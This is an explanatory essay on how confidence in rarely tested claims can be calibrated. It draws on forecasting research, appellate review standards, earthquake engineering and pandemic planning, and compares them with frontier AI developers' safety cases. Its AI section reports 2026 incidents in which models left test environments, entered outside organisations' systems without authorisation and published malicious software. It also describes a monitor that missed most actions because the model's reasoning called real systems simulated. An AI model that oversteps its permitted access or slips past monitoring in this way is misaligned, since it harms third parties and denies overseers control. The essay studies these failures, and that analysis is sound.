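# What appellate courts, building codes and pandemic planning teach about calibrating untested AI safety claims

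## How can anyone be calibrated about claims that are almost never tested?

People are well calibrated when their claims prove true about as often as their stated confidence implies. If they make a hundred claims at 90% confidence, about ninety should be right. Weather forecasters can check their calibration every day, but people in some other fields cannot. An appellate court upholds a conviction, an engineer certifies that a hospital will stand through a severe earthquake, and a health ministry ranks the threat from a new strain of influenza. They act on these judgments long before anyone learns whether they were right, if anyone ever does.

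Here, a verdict is an event or finding that shows whether a claim was true. (A court's decision is called a ruling here, because it is itself a claim that can be right or wrong.) A claim is untested if it has no verdict yet and nobody can easily get one. Developers of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time together with the software around them, now make untested claims too. Some of these appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Courts, engineers and pandemic planners have made untested claims for much longer, and some of those claims were eventually tested.

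### Scoring confidence against outcomes

Calibration is a property of a set of claims rather than of any single claim. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she may still be perfectly calibrated, because one in ten such days should be dry. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give a hypothetical example of two forecasters who each make 1,000 next-day forecasts, using each of ten probabilities on 100 days.

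| Stated chance of rain | Rainy days out of 100, forecaster A | Rainy days out of 100, forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1 |
| 15% | 15 | 1 |
| 25% | 25 | 1 |
| 35% | 35 | 1 |
| 45% | 45 | 1 |
| 55% | 55 | 99 |
| 65% | 65 | 99 |
| 75% | 75 | 99 |
| 85% | 85 | 99 |
| 95% | 95 | 99 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, while Forecaster B is badly calibrated. On the hundred days when B gave a 45% chance of rain, it rained once. B's probabilities are too close to 50%, but they separate wet days from dry ones almost without error, so B is more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

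The usual way to score both qualities together comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by hedging. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

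B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a chance of 90%, 70%, 60% and 20% on four days, and it rains on only the first two. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.04, and the Brier score is their average, 0.125. Zero is perfect, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Brier's original version counts each gap twice, once for rain and once for no rain, so its values are double these. On that doubled scale, forecaster A scores 0.34 and forecaster B scores 0.18, which is much better. A good Brier score therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is calibrated. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being useful. Someone who answers 30% every day, in a place where it rains on three days in ten, is calibrated but doesn't help anyone pick out the dry days.

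Both measures require a fair number of outcomes. Suppose an expert claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. After ten claims have been tested, there is still about a 15% chance that nine or ten of them were right, which would make the expert look well calibrated. Few engineers will see ten of their own buildings go through a severe earthquake.

### Learning with and without feedback

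Weather forecasters are good at calibration. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. But members of one Weather Bureau section complained when their six-hour rain forecasts were first scored. Brier attributed the complaints partly to misunderstanding and partly to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much certainty.

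Laboratory work supports this. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and gave them feedback before each of the last three. Feedback about calibration itself improved their calibration. Each person made 220 forecasts with prompt scoring, an opportunity no earthquake engineer will ever get.

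Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuitions of fire commanders and nurses, expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Financiers, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts often get such feedback on their short-term work. Feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", but the confidence they earned on the short-term work carries over anyway. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise. People can't tell where their skill stops by how certain they feel, because certainty depends more on how well the evidence hangs together than on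 how good it is, and weak evidence that repeats itself can make them very sure.

Kahneman and Klein's paper lists structural engineers among the people who know the limits of their competence and refer questions to better-placed colleagues. It also cites an earlier review by James Shanteau, which lists court judges among the occupations whose experienced members performed poorly. Neither remark is strong evidence of how well these professions judge untested claims. Engineers get plain feedback about sagging floors and cracked walls but hardly any about collapse, so by Kahneman and Klein's own reasoning, skill at the everyday task need not extend to the rare one. The paper is also about intuition, whereas engineers mostly calculate. Calculation helps, but someone still has to choose the numbers that go into it.

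Feedback can also be worse than none. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes kind environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from wicked ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. Its example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients. His predictions always came true, which made him look very well calibrated, but he was infecting the patients himself. The paper attributes such failures to a mismatch between the setting in which people learn and the setting in which they apply what they learned. More cases will help if the mismatch is random, but may only make people surer of the wrong lesson if it is systematic.

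Data on experts in general show the same problem. Nane and Cooke reanalysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies, all on questions from the experts' own fields with known answers. Each expert gave a low, a middle and a high value, with the truth meant to fall outside the low-to-high range one time in ten. But the true values clustered at the extremes of the experts' distributions. In one of the studies, by Bamber and colleagues on ice sheets, twenty experts answered sixteen such questions, and on one question the truth was at or above eighteen of the twenty experts' high values. Experts can all be wrong together, so their agreement is a poor substitute for a test result.

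### What a clean record can show

People who lack a verdict often point out that nothing has gone wrong so far. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how much such a record shows. If failure has the same probability *p* on every trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher failure rate, a run of *n* clean trials would happen less than one time in twenty. So 300 clean trials rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%.

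*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a test of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The older agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try the new one on 167 patients and see no reactions. The upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the older agent's risk, so the doctors cannot conclude that the new agent is no worse. They would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction to conclude that.

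The assumptions matter a great deal. Trials that share a hidden cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Past trials are a poor guide to future ones if the failure rate changes over time or if test conditions differ from real use. Someone must also have been able to see a failure when it happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long.

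The bound also leaves out what people knew beforehand. Winkler and colleagues start instead from the belief that the new agent probably resembles the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. With the same 167 patients, this lowers the bound from 1.8% to 0.11%. The whole difference comes from the prior belief, so the new bound is only as reliable as the grounds for that belief. They are also wary of quoting the worst plausible figure to be safe. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in a screening programme after some 13,000 negatives. If her doctors had taken the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. The best estimate of that rate gave about 5%, so the cautious figure for the test would have understated the child's risk.

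Testing for very rare failures takes impractically long. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that a civil airliner suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. This requirement is less extreme than it looks, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But an observer with no prior belief, who has watched a program run for some number of hours without failing, can give it only even odds of running for as long again without failing. To reach even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

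Fixing faults during testing doesn't save much time either. In one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first, and each later fault is harder to find and matters less.

The rest of the confidence has to come from sources other than testing, such as the quality of the design or the past success of the development method. Littlewood and Strigini find these sources weak as well. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success on the next project is 11/12. That leaves an 8% chance of failure, which is far higher than one in a billion.

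Computers have since become fast enough to simulate enormous amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, grant that this moves the limit, and they reject the idea that one numerical ceiling applies to every system. Once test runs are plentiful, though, the doubt shifts to whether the simulated environment and the program that checks the results can be trusted. They also disagree with engineers they respect who oppose giving any probabilities for design faults, arguing that such figures waste effort and tempt people to fool themselves. They reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that a calculation that ends in low confidence is still useful. That seems right, but the critics still have a point about calculations that end in high confidence, because later events are unlikely to correct them.

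### Four kinds of verdict

The verdict on a claim can be absent or delayed. It is absent when the event that would test the claim has not happened and may not happen in the lifetime of anyone involved, which leaves nothing to score. A delayed verdict arrives years later, when the people who made the claim have moved on and their successors use other methods, so it scores the old methods.

A partial verdict shows people a proxy for what they made the claim about. When a building survives moderate shaking, people learn that it can withstand that much, but not how much more it could have withstood. Hogarth and colleagues describe the same gap among managers, who notice when an employee falls short of a task but not how much more the employee could have done.

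A selective verdict is the most misleading kind because it looks like a track record, but only some errors come to light, and they are not a random sample. An employer who hires on a test score never finds out how the rejected candidates would have performed. If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and five of those errors surface, the visible error rate is 0.5% and the real one is 5%. Collecting another thousand decisions of the same sort would not narrow the gap.

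### Verdicts in law, engineering and pandemic planning

An appellate court reviews a lower court's decision, usually on the written record and without hearing the witnesses again. A higher court may later reverse its ruling. The reversal is final for the parties and settles what the law requires of them, but it shows only that the later judges disagreed, and they may be the ones who were wrong. When DNA testing clears a prisoner whose conviction the court upheld, it shows that the conviction was an error, regardless of how any higher court ruled. Such evidence comes late and only for a highly selected set of cases, because someone must have kept a sample and someone must look for it. On a pure question of law, there may be no later evidence that could show the court was wrong, because the highest court's answer is the law until that court or a legislature changes it.

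A structural engineer claims that a building has only a small chance of collapse under shaking of a stated strength. The full test of that claim is an earthquake of that strength at that site, which most buildings never experience. Weaker earthquakes and laboratory tests on single columns and joints provide partial tests. A strong earthquake under a city tests hundreds of buildings in a minute, and earthquake records are the closest thing the field has to a scored forecast. But those buildings went through the same event, and many share a code and local building habits, so 300 survivors in one city fall far short of the 300 independent trials that the rule of three requires.

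Pandemic planners make claims about how likely and how severe a threat is, and about how well a country would cope with it. The main test of both is a pandemic. Between pandemics, planners have only exercises and smaller outbreaks, which are partial tests at best. Even a real pandemic does little to show whether 2% or 5% was the better estimate of the yearly chance, though it can expose a bad plan within weeks. Planners can also affect whether their predictions come true. The typhoid doctor made his come true by his own actions, but a planner's warning may lead to early action that keeps the outbreak small. The warning will then look like a false alarm, and a simple tally of hits and misses would count that success as an error.

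## What do AI developers claim about safety, and how sure do they say they are?

Frontier developers publish most of their safety claims in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its test results. A risk report covers several of a company's models, sometimes including unreleased ones, and estimates the danger they pose.

Developers began publishing safety documents voluntarily, but the law now requires some of them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It doesn't require developers to attach probabilities to their conclusions. The European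 Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, though most of the documentation goes to regulators rather than the public.

### Four kinds of claim

The most basic claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that the model falls below CB-2, a threshold concerning chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards from the previous model, Claude Fable 5.

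If a model does have a dangerous ability, the developer can claim that safeguards will stop people from using it. Claude Fable 5 runs with classifiers, programs that detect hacking requests and divert them to an older model. Anthropic concluded in the Fable 5 system card that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". But safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were not running on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, a lapse that attempts to break the filters would not have revealed.

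A third claim is that a model lacks harmful aims. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) lists six ways Claude Mythos Preview could cause serious harm, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of them. Its tests had found no hidden harmful tendencies, so the model either had none, concealed them, or had some that the tests failed to bring out. Anthropic thought concealment unlikely because the model was poor at keeping secrets. It could not rule out the last possibility, since no set of tests covers every situation, but thought it less likely because the tests drew on real use inside the company.

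Finally, a developer can claim that a new model is no riskier than an earlier one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic notes that it had rated the risk from an earlier model, Fable 5, as very low, that Opus 5 is not more capable overall, and that Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties". Comparing the models saves a great deal of work, but the conclusion depends on the earlier model's rating.

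### Words in place of numbers

Anthropic states all four of these claims in words. Its ratings of the risk from misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour the developer did not intend, show how little such words can convey. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in a pilot report for the company, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk for Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April it rated Mythos Preview's risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rated the risk "very low", but higher than for earlier models in its line. The assessed risk could evidently rise and still be called "very low", and readers could not tell how much further it could rise before the label changed.

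On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk category in the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had listed the risk as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

These documents do contain some numbers, but none for how likely the safety claims are to be true. In April Anthropic reported that an automated monitor saw Mythos Preview break rules to finish a task, and then be dishonest about it or make it harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions (single responses by the model). That rate is not the probability that the claim about harmful aims is true.

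In the same document, Anthropic expected that a model that attempted one of the six routes would probably do so more than once, giving Anthropic's monitors several chances to detect it. To support this, Anthropic supposed that the model decides independently at each of *n* opportunities, and it chose the probability of an attempt that makes exactly one attempt as likely as possible, which is 1/n. The chance of exactly one attempt is then (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 37% when *n* is large. Anthropic took the other 63% as support, but more than half of that is the chance of no attempts at all. If the model does make an attempt, the same assumptions give a 58% chance that it makes only one. The calculation therefore doesn't support Anthropic's expectation, although it looks more precise than the words around it. A higher rate of attempts would make repeats likely, but nobody knows the rate.

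### How a safety case is built

A safety case uses arguments to link such claims to evidence and to each other. The claims are statements about the system or its surroundings, and the evidence is data such as test results. The arguments are the reasons why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example based on a published template for arguing that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. The top claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It splits into two claims, that the model would not make attackers more effective with known kinds of attack and that it poses no risk of new kinds. Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the second claim relies on watching for new kinds of attack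 after release.

Barrett and colleagues filled in that part with invented details. In their example, the company claims that it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within five, and the company will shut the model down within one more. The total is seven days only if there are no delays between the steps, so the argument needs a further claim that there are none, which critics can challenge once it is written down.

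The method they used, Assurance 2.0, comes from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The assessor first builds a case in which each step follows logically from the ones below it, then searches for defeaters, which are doubts that might undermine the case. In the example, a successful drill is the evidence that the company can shut the model down in a day, and a possible defeater is that staff under pressure would not follow the drill. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it threatens counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it. Finally, the assessor decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

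Assurance 2.0 also measures how much each piece of evidence contributed to confidence in a claim. One measure is the probability of the claim given the evidence minus its probability beforehand, P(C|E) − P(C). If an assessor was 90% sure before a test and 92% sure after it, nearly all of that confidence came from something other than the test. A second piece of evidence helps most when it differs in kind from the first, so a second monitoring service adds little if it detects the same attacks.

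### Putting probabilities on the parts

To calculate an overall probability, Barrett and colleagues needed a probability for each of the lowest-level claims, many of which are forecasts about people and companies. They had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. After each copy estimated the probabilities, they gave it a summary of all the answers and had it estimate again, for up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates roughly agreed. The final average gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed least.

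They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had known answers and dated from after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters. They then used it to estimate the probabilities of eight defeaters from the cyber template. Seven received between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the doubt that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. The eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, the extra training that evaluators use to bring out hidden abilities, received 19%. Over ten repetitions, the answers typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

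Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage, and it does let outsiders reproduce the figures. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and can easily make the same mistake. The Metaculus questions also had dates and clear outcomes, whereas "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has neither. Good calibration on the Metaculus questions therefore need not carry over to claims that are never resolved, for the reason Kahneman and Klein gave about human experts.

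The next step is to combine the probabilities. The seven-day claim rests on seven of them: one for each of the three steps, one for the assumption behind each step's evidence, and one for the claim that no time passes in between. Assurance 2.0 offers two formulas:

Product: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Sum of doubts: P ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

Multiplying the confidence levels for the seven claims gives the correct overall confidence if the claims are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower limit that holds even if they aren't. Barrett and colleagues used illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three steps, with further values for the assumptions. The product was 20%, and the lower limit fell below zero, so they rounded it up to zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, each of the seven claims needs about 99.3% confidence. The fragment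 they assessed is only a small part of a full safety case.

They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about how executives or attackers will behave. The formulas can also give a thorough case a lower score than a sketchy one, because each extra claim that leaves any doubt lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust for this by hand, but that brings back the personal judgement that the calculation was meant to limit. They advise using the numbers only to compare versions of an argument, and Barrett and colleagues agree. In an interview study that the paper cites, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

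One of their suggestions is to put the probability in the claim itself. A developer would replace "no unacceptable risk" with a claim that the chance of cyber harm above a stated cost is no more than a stated percentage, which would at least define what counts as harm.

The results might also improve if several different arguments supported the same claim, since the seven-day example fails if any one part fails. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this structure. Its third main claim is that severe misalignment present across many situations and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the results of the alignment tests each make it "unlikely", while the training process and experiments with deliberately bad training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Four reasons can justify more confidence than any one of them, but only if they don't share a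 weakness. For example, if a model behaved well only because it recognised tests, that could undermine several of the reasons at once.

### Will companies make strong safety cases?

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues argued that as AI systems become more capable, developers should have to explain why their systems are safe enough, through safety cases like those already used in nuclear power and aviation. They conceded that there was "still little clarity" about what a safety case for AI would look like.

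Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases start from a finished model and justify its release on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. The researchers point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing it by firing birds at it is only one part of the argument for its safety. They also reject a suggestion that a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems, and think these may matter more as systems become harder to understand. Unless AI developers adopt the techniques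 of nuclear power and aviation, the researchers argue, a safety case may become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision someone has already made. Developers also couldn't then cite the success of those industries as a reason to expect their own.

That last point is hard to answer. Still, long use supports safety cases less than either side assumes, because decades of use in nuclear power don't by themselves show how often the cases' conclusions were right.

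Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will make strong safety cases, as he argues in his 2025 essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. He also thinks that writing these cases damages people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. Barrett and colleagues share part of his worry, because a developer writing a safety case sets out to show that its own system is safe. They recommend bringing in outsiders to find flaws, and cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

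Outside reviews of Anthropic's arguments give some evidence on this dispute. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed in March that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that its confidence came partly from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In a separate review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the argument about automated research overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

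The reviewers' independence was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. So far, Greenblatt seems to be right about the strength of companies' arguments. They are long and structured, but sympathetic reviewers find parts of them weak. Anthropic wrote in April that errors in its training, monitoring and security reflected a standard of rigour too low for more capable models.

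### The test incidents of 2026

A few months later, unplanned incidents tested some of these claims. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Claude Mythos 5 on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

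The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which Anthropic added a fourth incident of its own. In all four, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that outside systems installed.

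In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies, shown single results from the incident without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

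In April Anthropic had correctly warned that Mythos Preview would occasionally ignore instructions and common-sense norms to get around an obstacle, even at the risk of damage, and that Anthropic's test environments might sometimes be misconfigured. But the company had not foreseen how severe the behaviour could be, and its checks before release did not reveal this. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real, and that had no permitted solution.

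None of these statements can be scored for accuracy. "Occasionally" fits almost any outcome. The "very low" rating concerned catastrophe, and no catastrophe occurred. The 0.0002% figure measured attempts to hide or lie about rule-breaking, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents. We could score the April document only if someone had written down a probability that a model would enter an outside system without permission during the following year.

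A measured rate would also have been of little help unless it specified the conditions it applied to. The first three incidents comprised six of about 141,000 recorded runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The chance of harm depended mostly on how often that unusual situation arose, and ordinary testing had not included it.

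In April, Anthropic's best guess was that its monitoring had a high detection rate for most kinds of misalignment in individual records. When it later ran its August monitoring system on the three main incidents, the system caught two but would probably have missed the worst. In that incident, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. This is only partial evidence against the April claim, because the models and the monitor had changed since then.

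The comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5 held up better. In the simulated incident, Opus 5 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5, which is another configuration of the same model as Fable 5. On this test, at least, Opus 5 was no worse than the earlier model. But the "very low" rating carried over from that model was replaced three weeks after the Opus 5 system card came out. Anthropic changed it to "low" in August, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

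Anthropic's search for causes also supports the York critique. The company found no single root cause, but it now regrets one training decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when a task was impossible within the rules. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises probably made the model more misaligned. A safety case that began with the finished model would not have covered that decision.

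The fourth incident shows that a safety record can look cleaner than it is. It took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search missed it, and staff found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million records then found no other case as severe. In March, METR had taken some comfort from Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident, but the January break-in had already happened and nobody had noticed it.

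## How do appellate courts limit their claims, and does their certainty track being right?

US federal courts also state their confidence in words, but legal rules fix what many of those words mean. Trials are held in district courts. The losing side can appeal to one of thirteen courts of appeals, where three judges usually decide the case from the trial record and the lawyers' written arguments. The Supreme Court can then review the case, but it turns down nearly all requests to do so. State courts have similar levels, and state prisoners who lose there can ask a federal court to review their convictions through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment.

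### Standards of review

Appellate judges apply a standard of review, which sets how sure they must be that the decision below was wrong before they overturn it, so they often don't ask whether it was right. On a question of law, such as what a statute means, they reach their own answer and give no weight to the trial judge's. They reverse a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, which means that the whole record leaves them with a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. When the law leaves a choice to the trial judge, such as whether a jury may hear a particular expert, they look for abuse of discretion, meaning a choice outside the range open to a reasonable judge.

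Appellate judges defer even more to juries. When a defendant argues that the evidence was too weak to convict, the judges view it in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational jury could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

| Standard | Example of a question | What the court asserts if it upholds the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh review | What does this statute mean? | The answer was correct |
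| Clear error | Why did the employer reject her? | The finding was plausible on this record |
| Abuse of discretion | Should the jury have heard this expert? | A reasonable judge could have chosen this |
| Sufficiency of the evidence | Did the prosecution prove guilt? | A rational jury could have convicted |

The difference decided a dispute over a job in Bessemer City, North Carolina. In 1975 the city needed a new recreation director, and Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher, was the only woman among eight applicants. A committee of four men and one woman chose a younger man, and only the woman voted for Anderson. A federal trial judge found that Anderson was better qualified and that the committee had rejected her because of her sex. The court of appeals weighed the evidence itself and reversed the judge's decision.

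In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding that Anderson was the better candidate without saying that it agreed. The justices thought the record supported either view of the two candidates' qualifications, and they would have let either stand if a trial judge had adopted it. Under the clear-error standard, they had to say only that the trial judge's answer was permissible, whereas fresh review would have required them to choose between the two views.

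When a trial judge's finding survives two appeals, the two appellate courts have asked only whether it was plausible. They have good reasons to defer, since the trial judge watched the witnesses and they have only a transcript. But their agreement adds less support than it seems to, because people can easily mistake it for three courts reaching the same finding independently.

### Leaving questions open

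Courts also limit their claims by deciding a case on the narrowest ground that will settle it. In *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018), a Colorado baker had refused to make a wedding cake for a same-sex couple, and the state's civil rights commission had ruled against him. The Supreme Court ruled for the baker because some commissioners had shown hostility to his religion. It left open whether a business could refuse such a request if officials had treated it neutrally. The ruling was narrow but definite about what the commission had done wrong. It could be wrong in fewer ways than a broad ruling, but it gave less guidance for later disputes.

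A court can also assume a point without deciding it. Leonel Herrera, whom Texas had sentenced to death, argued that new evidence proved his innocence. In 1993 the Supreme Court assumed, for the sake of argument, that the Constitution forbids executing someone who makes a "truly persuasive" showing of innocence. It then ruled that Herrera's evidence fell far short. A court can do this only if the assumption favours the side that loses. Herrera would have lost whether or not the constitutional right he claimed exists, so the Court didn't need to decide that question.

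The assumption kept the Court from committing itself, but other prisoners suffered for it. Garrett (2008), in *Judging Innocence*, studied convicted people whom DNA testing later cleared. Before the tests, five of them had argued that their innocence alone entitled them to release, and all five lost. Fifteen years after Herrera's case, no prisoner had won with that constitutional argument.

The Supreme Court often waits to decide a new question until several lower courts have ruled on it. In October 2014 it declined to review rulings by three federal courts of appeals striking down state bans on same-sex marriage. A month later the Sixth Circuit upheld such bans. With the lower courts now in conflict, the Supreme Court took up the question in January 2015 and struck down the bans that June. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had argued in a 1995 dissent that a period of "percolation" in the lower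 courts can produce a better informed and more lasting answer.

Several courts examining one question on different facts can expose problems that a single court would miss. But later judges read the earlier rulings, so five courts that agree are not five independent trials. People in different states may also live under different rules for years while the Supreme Court waits to take up the question. The Court tends to choose questions that have divided the lower courts, so its reversal rate is a poor measure of how often those courts are wrong in general.

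Judges who disagree with a ruling can publish a dissent. This doesn't weaken the result, because a court of appeals ruling by two votes to one binds the parties as firmly as a unanimous one. Readers can see how the court divided and examine the dissenting judges' objections to its reasoning.

### When a court calls an error harmless

The harmless-error test, by contrast, requires a court to claim more. Appellate judges may find that a trial violated the defendant's constitutional rights and still uphold the conviction. Since *Chapman v. California* (1967), they can generally do so on direct appeal if the prosecution shows beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the conviction. To decide that, the judges must estimate what the jury would have done without the error, which nobody can test directly.

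For some rights, the burden falls on the defendant instead. In *Innocence, Harmless Error, and Federal Wrongful Conviction Law*, Garrett (2005) pointed out that the Supreme Court has built separate harmless-error rules into several fair-trial rights. For instance, a prisoner whose lawyer performed badly must also show that this affected the outcome.

Judges who apply the *Chapman* test are supposed to ask how the error affected the jury, not whether they think the defendant is guilty. In practice the two questions are hard to keep apart, because an error is less likely to change the result when the other evidence is strong. In 1994 a federal appeals court considered the case of Larry Holdren, a West Virginia prisoner. Early DNA testing had contradicted an expert's trial testimony about hairs. The judges acknowledged this and called it "at most harmless error", but later DNA testing cleared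 Holdren.

### What confident wording goes with

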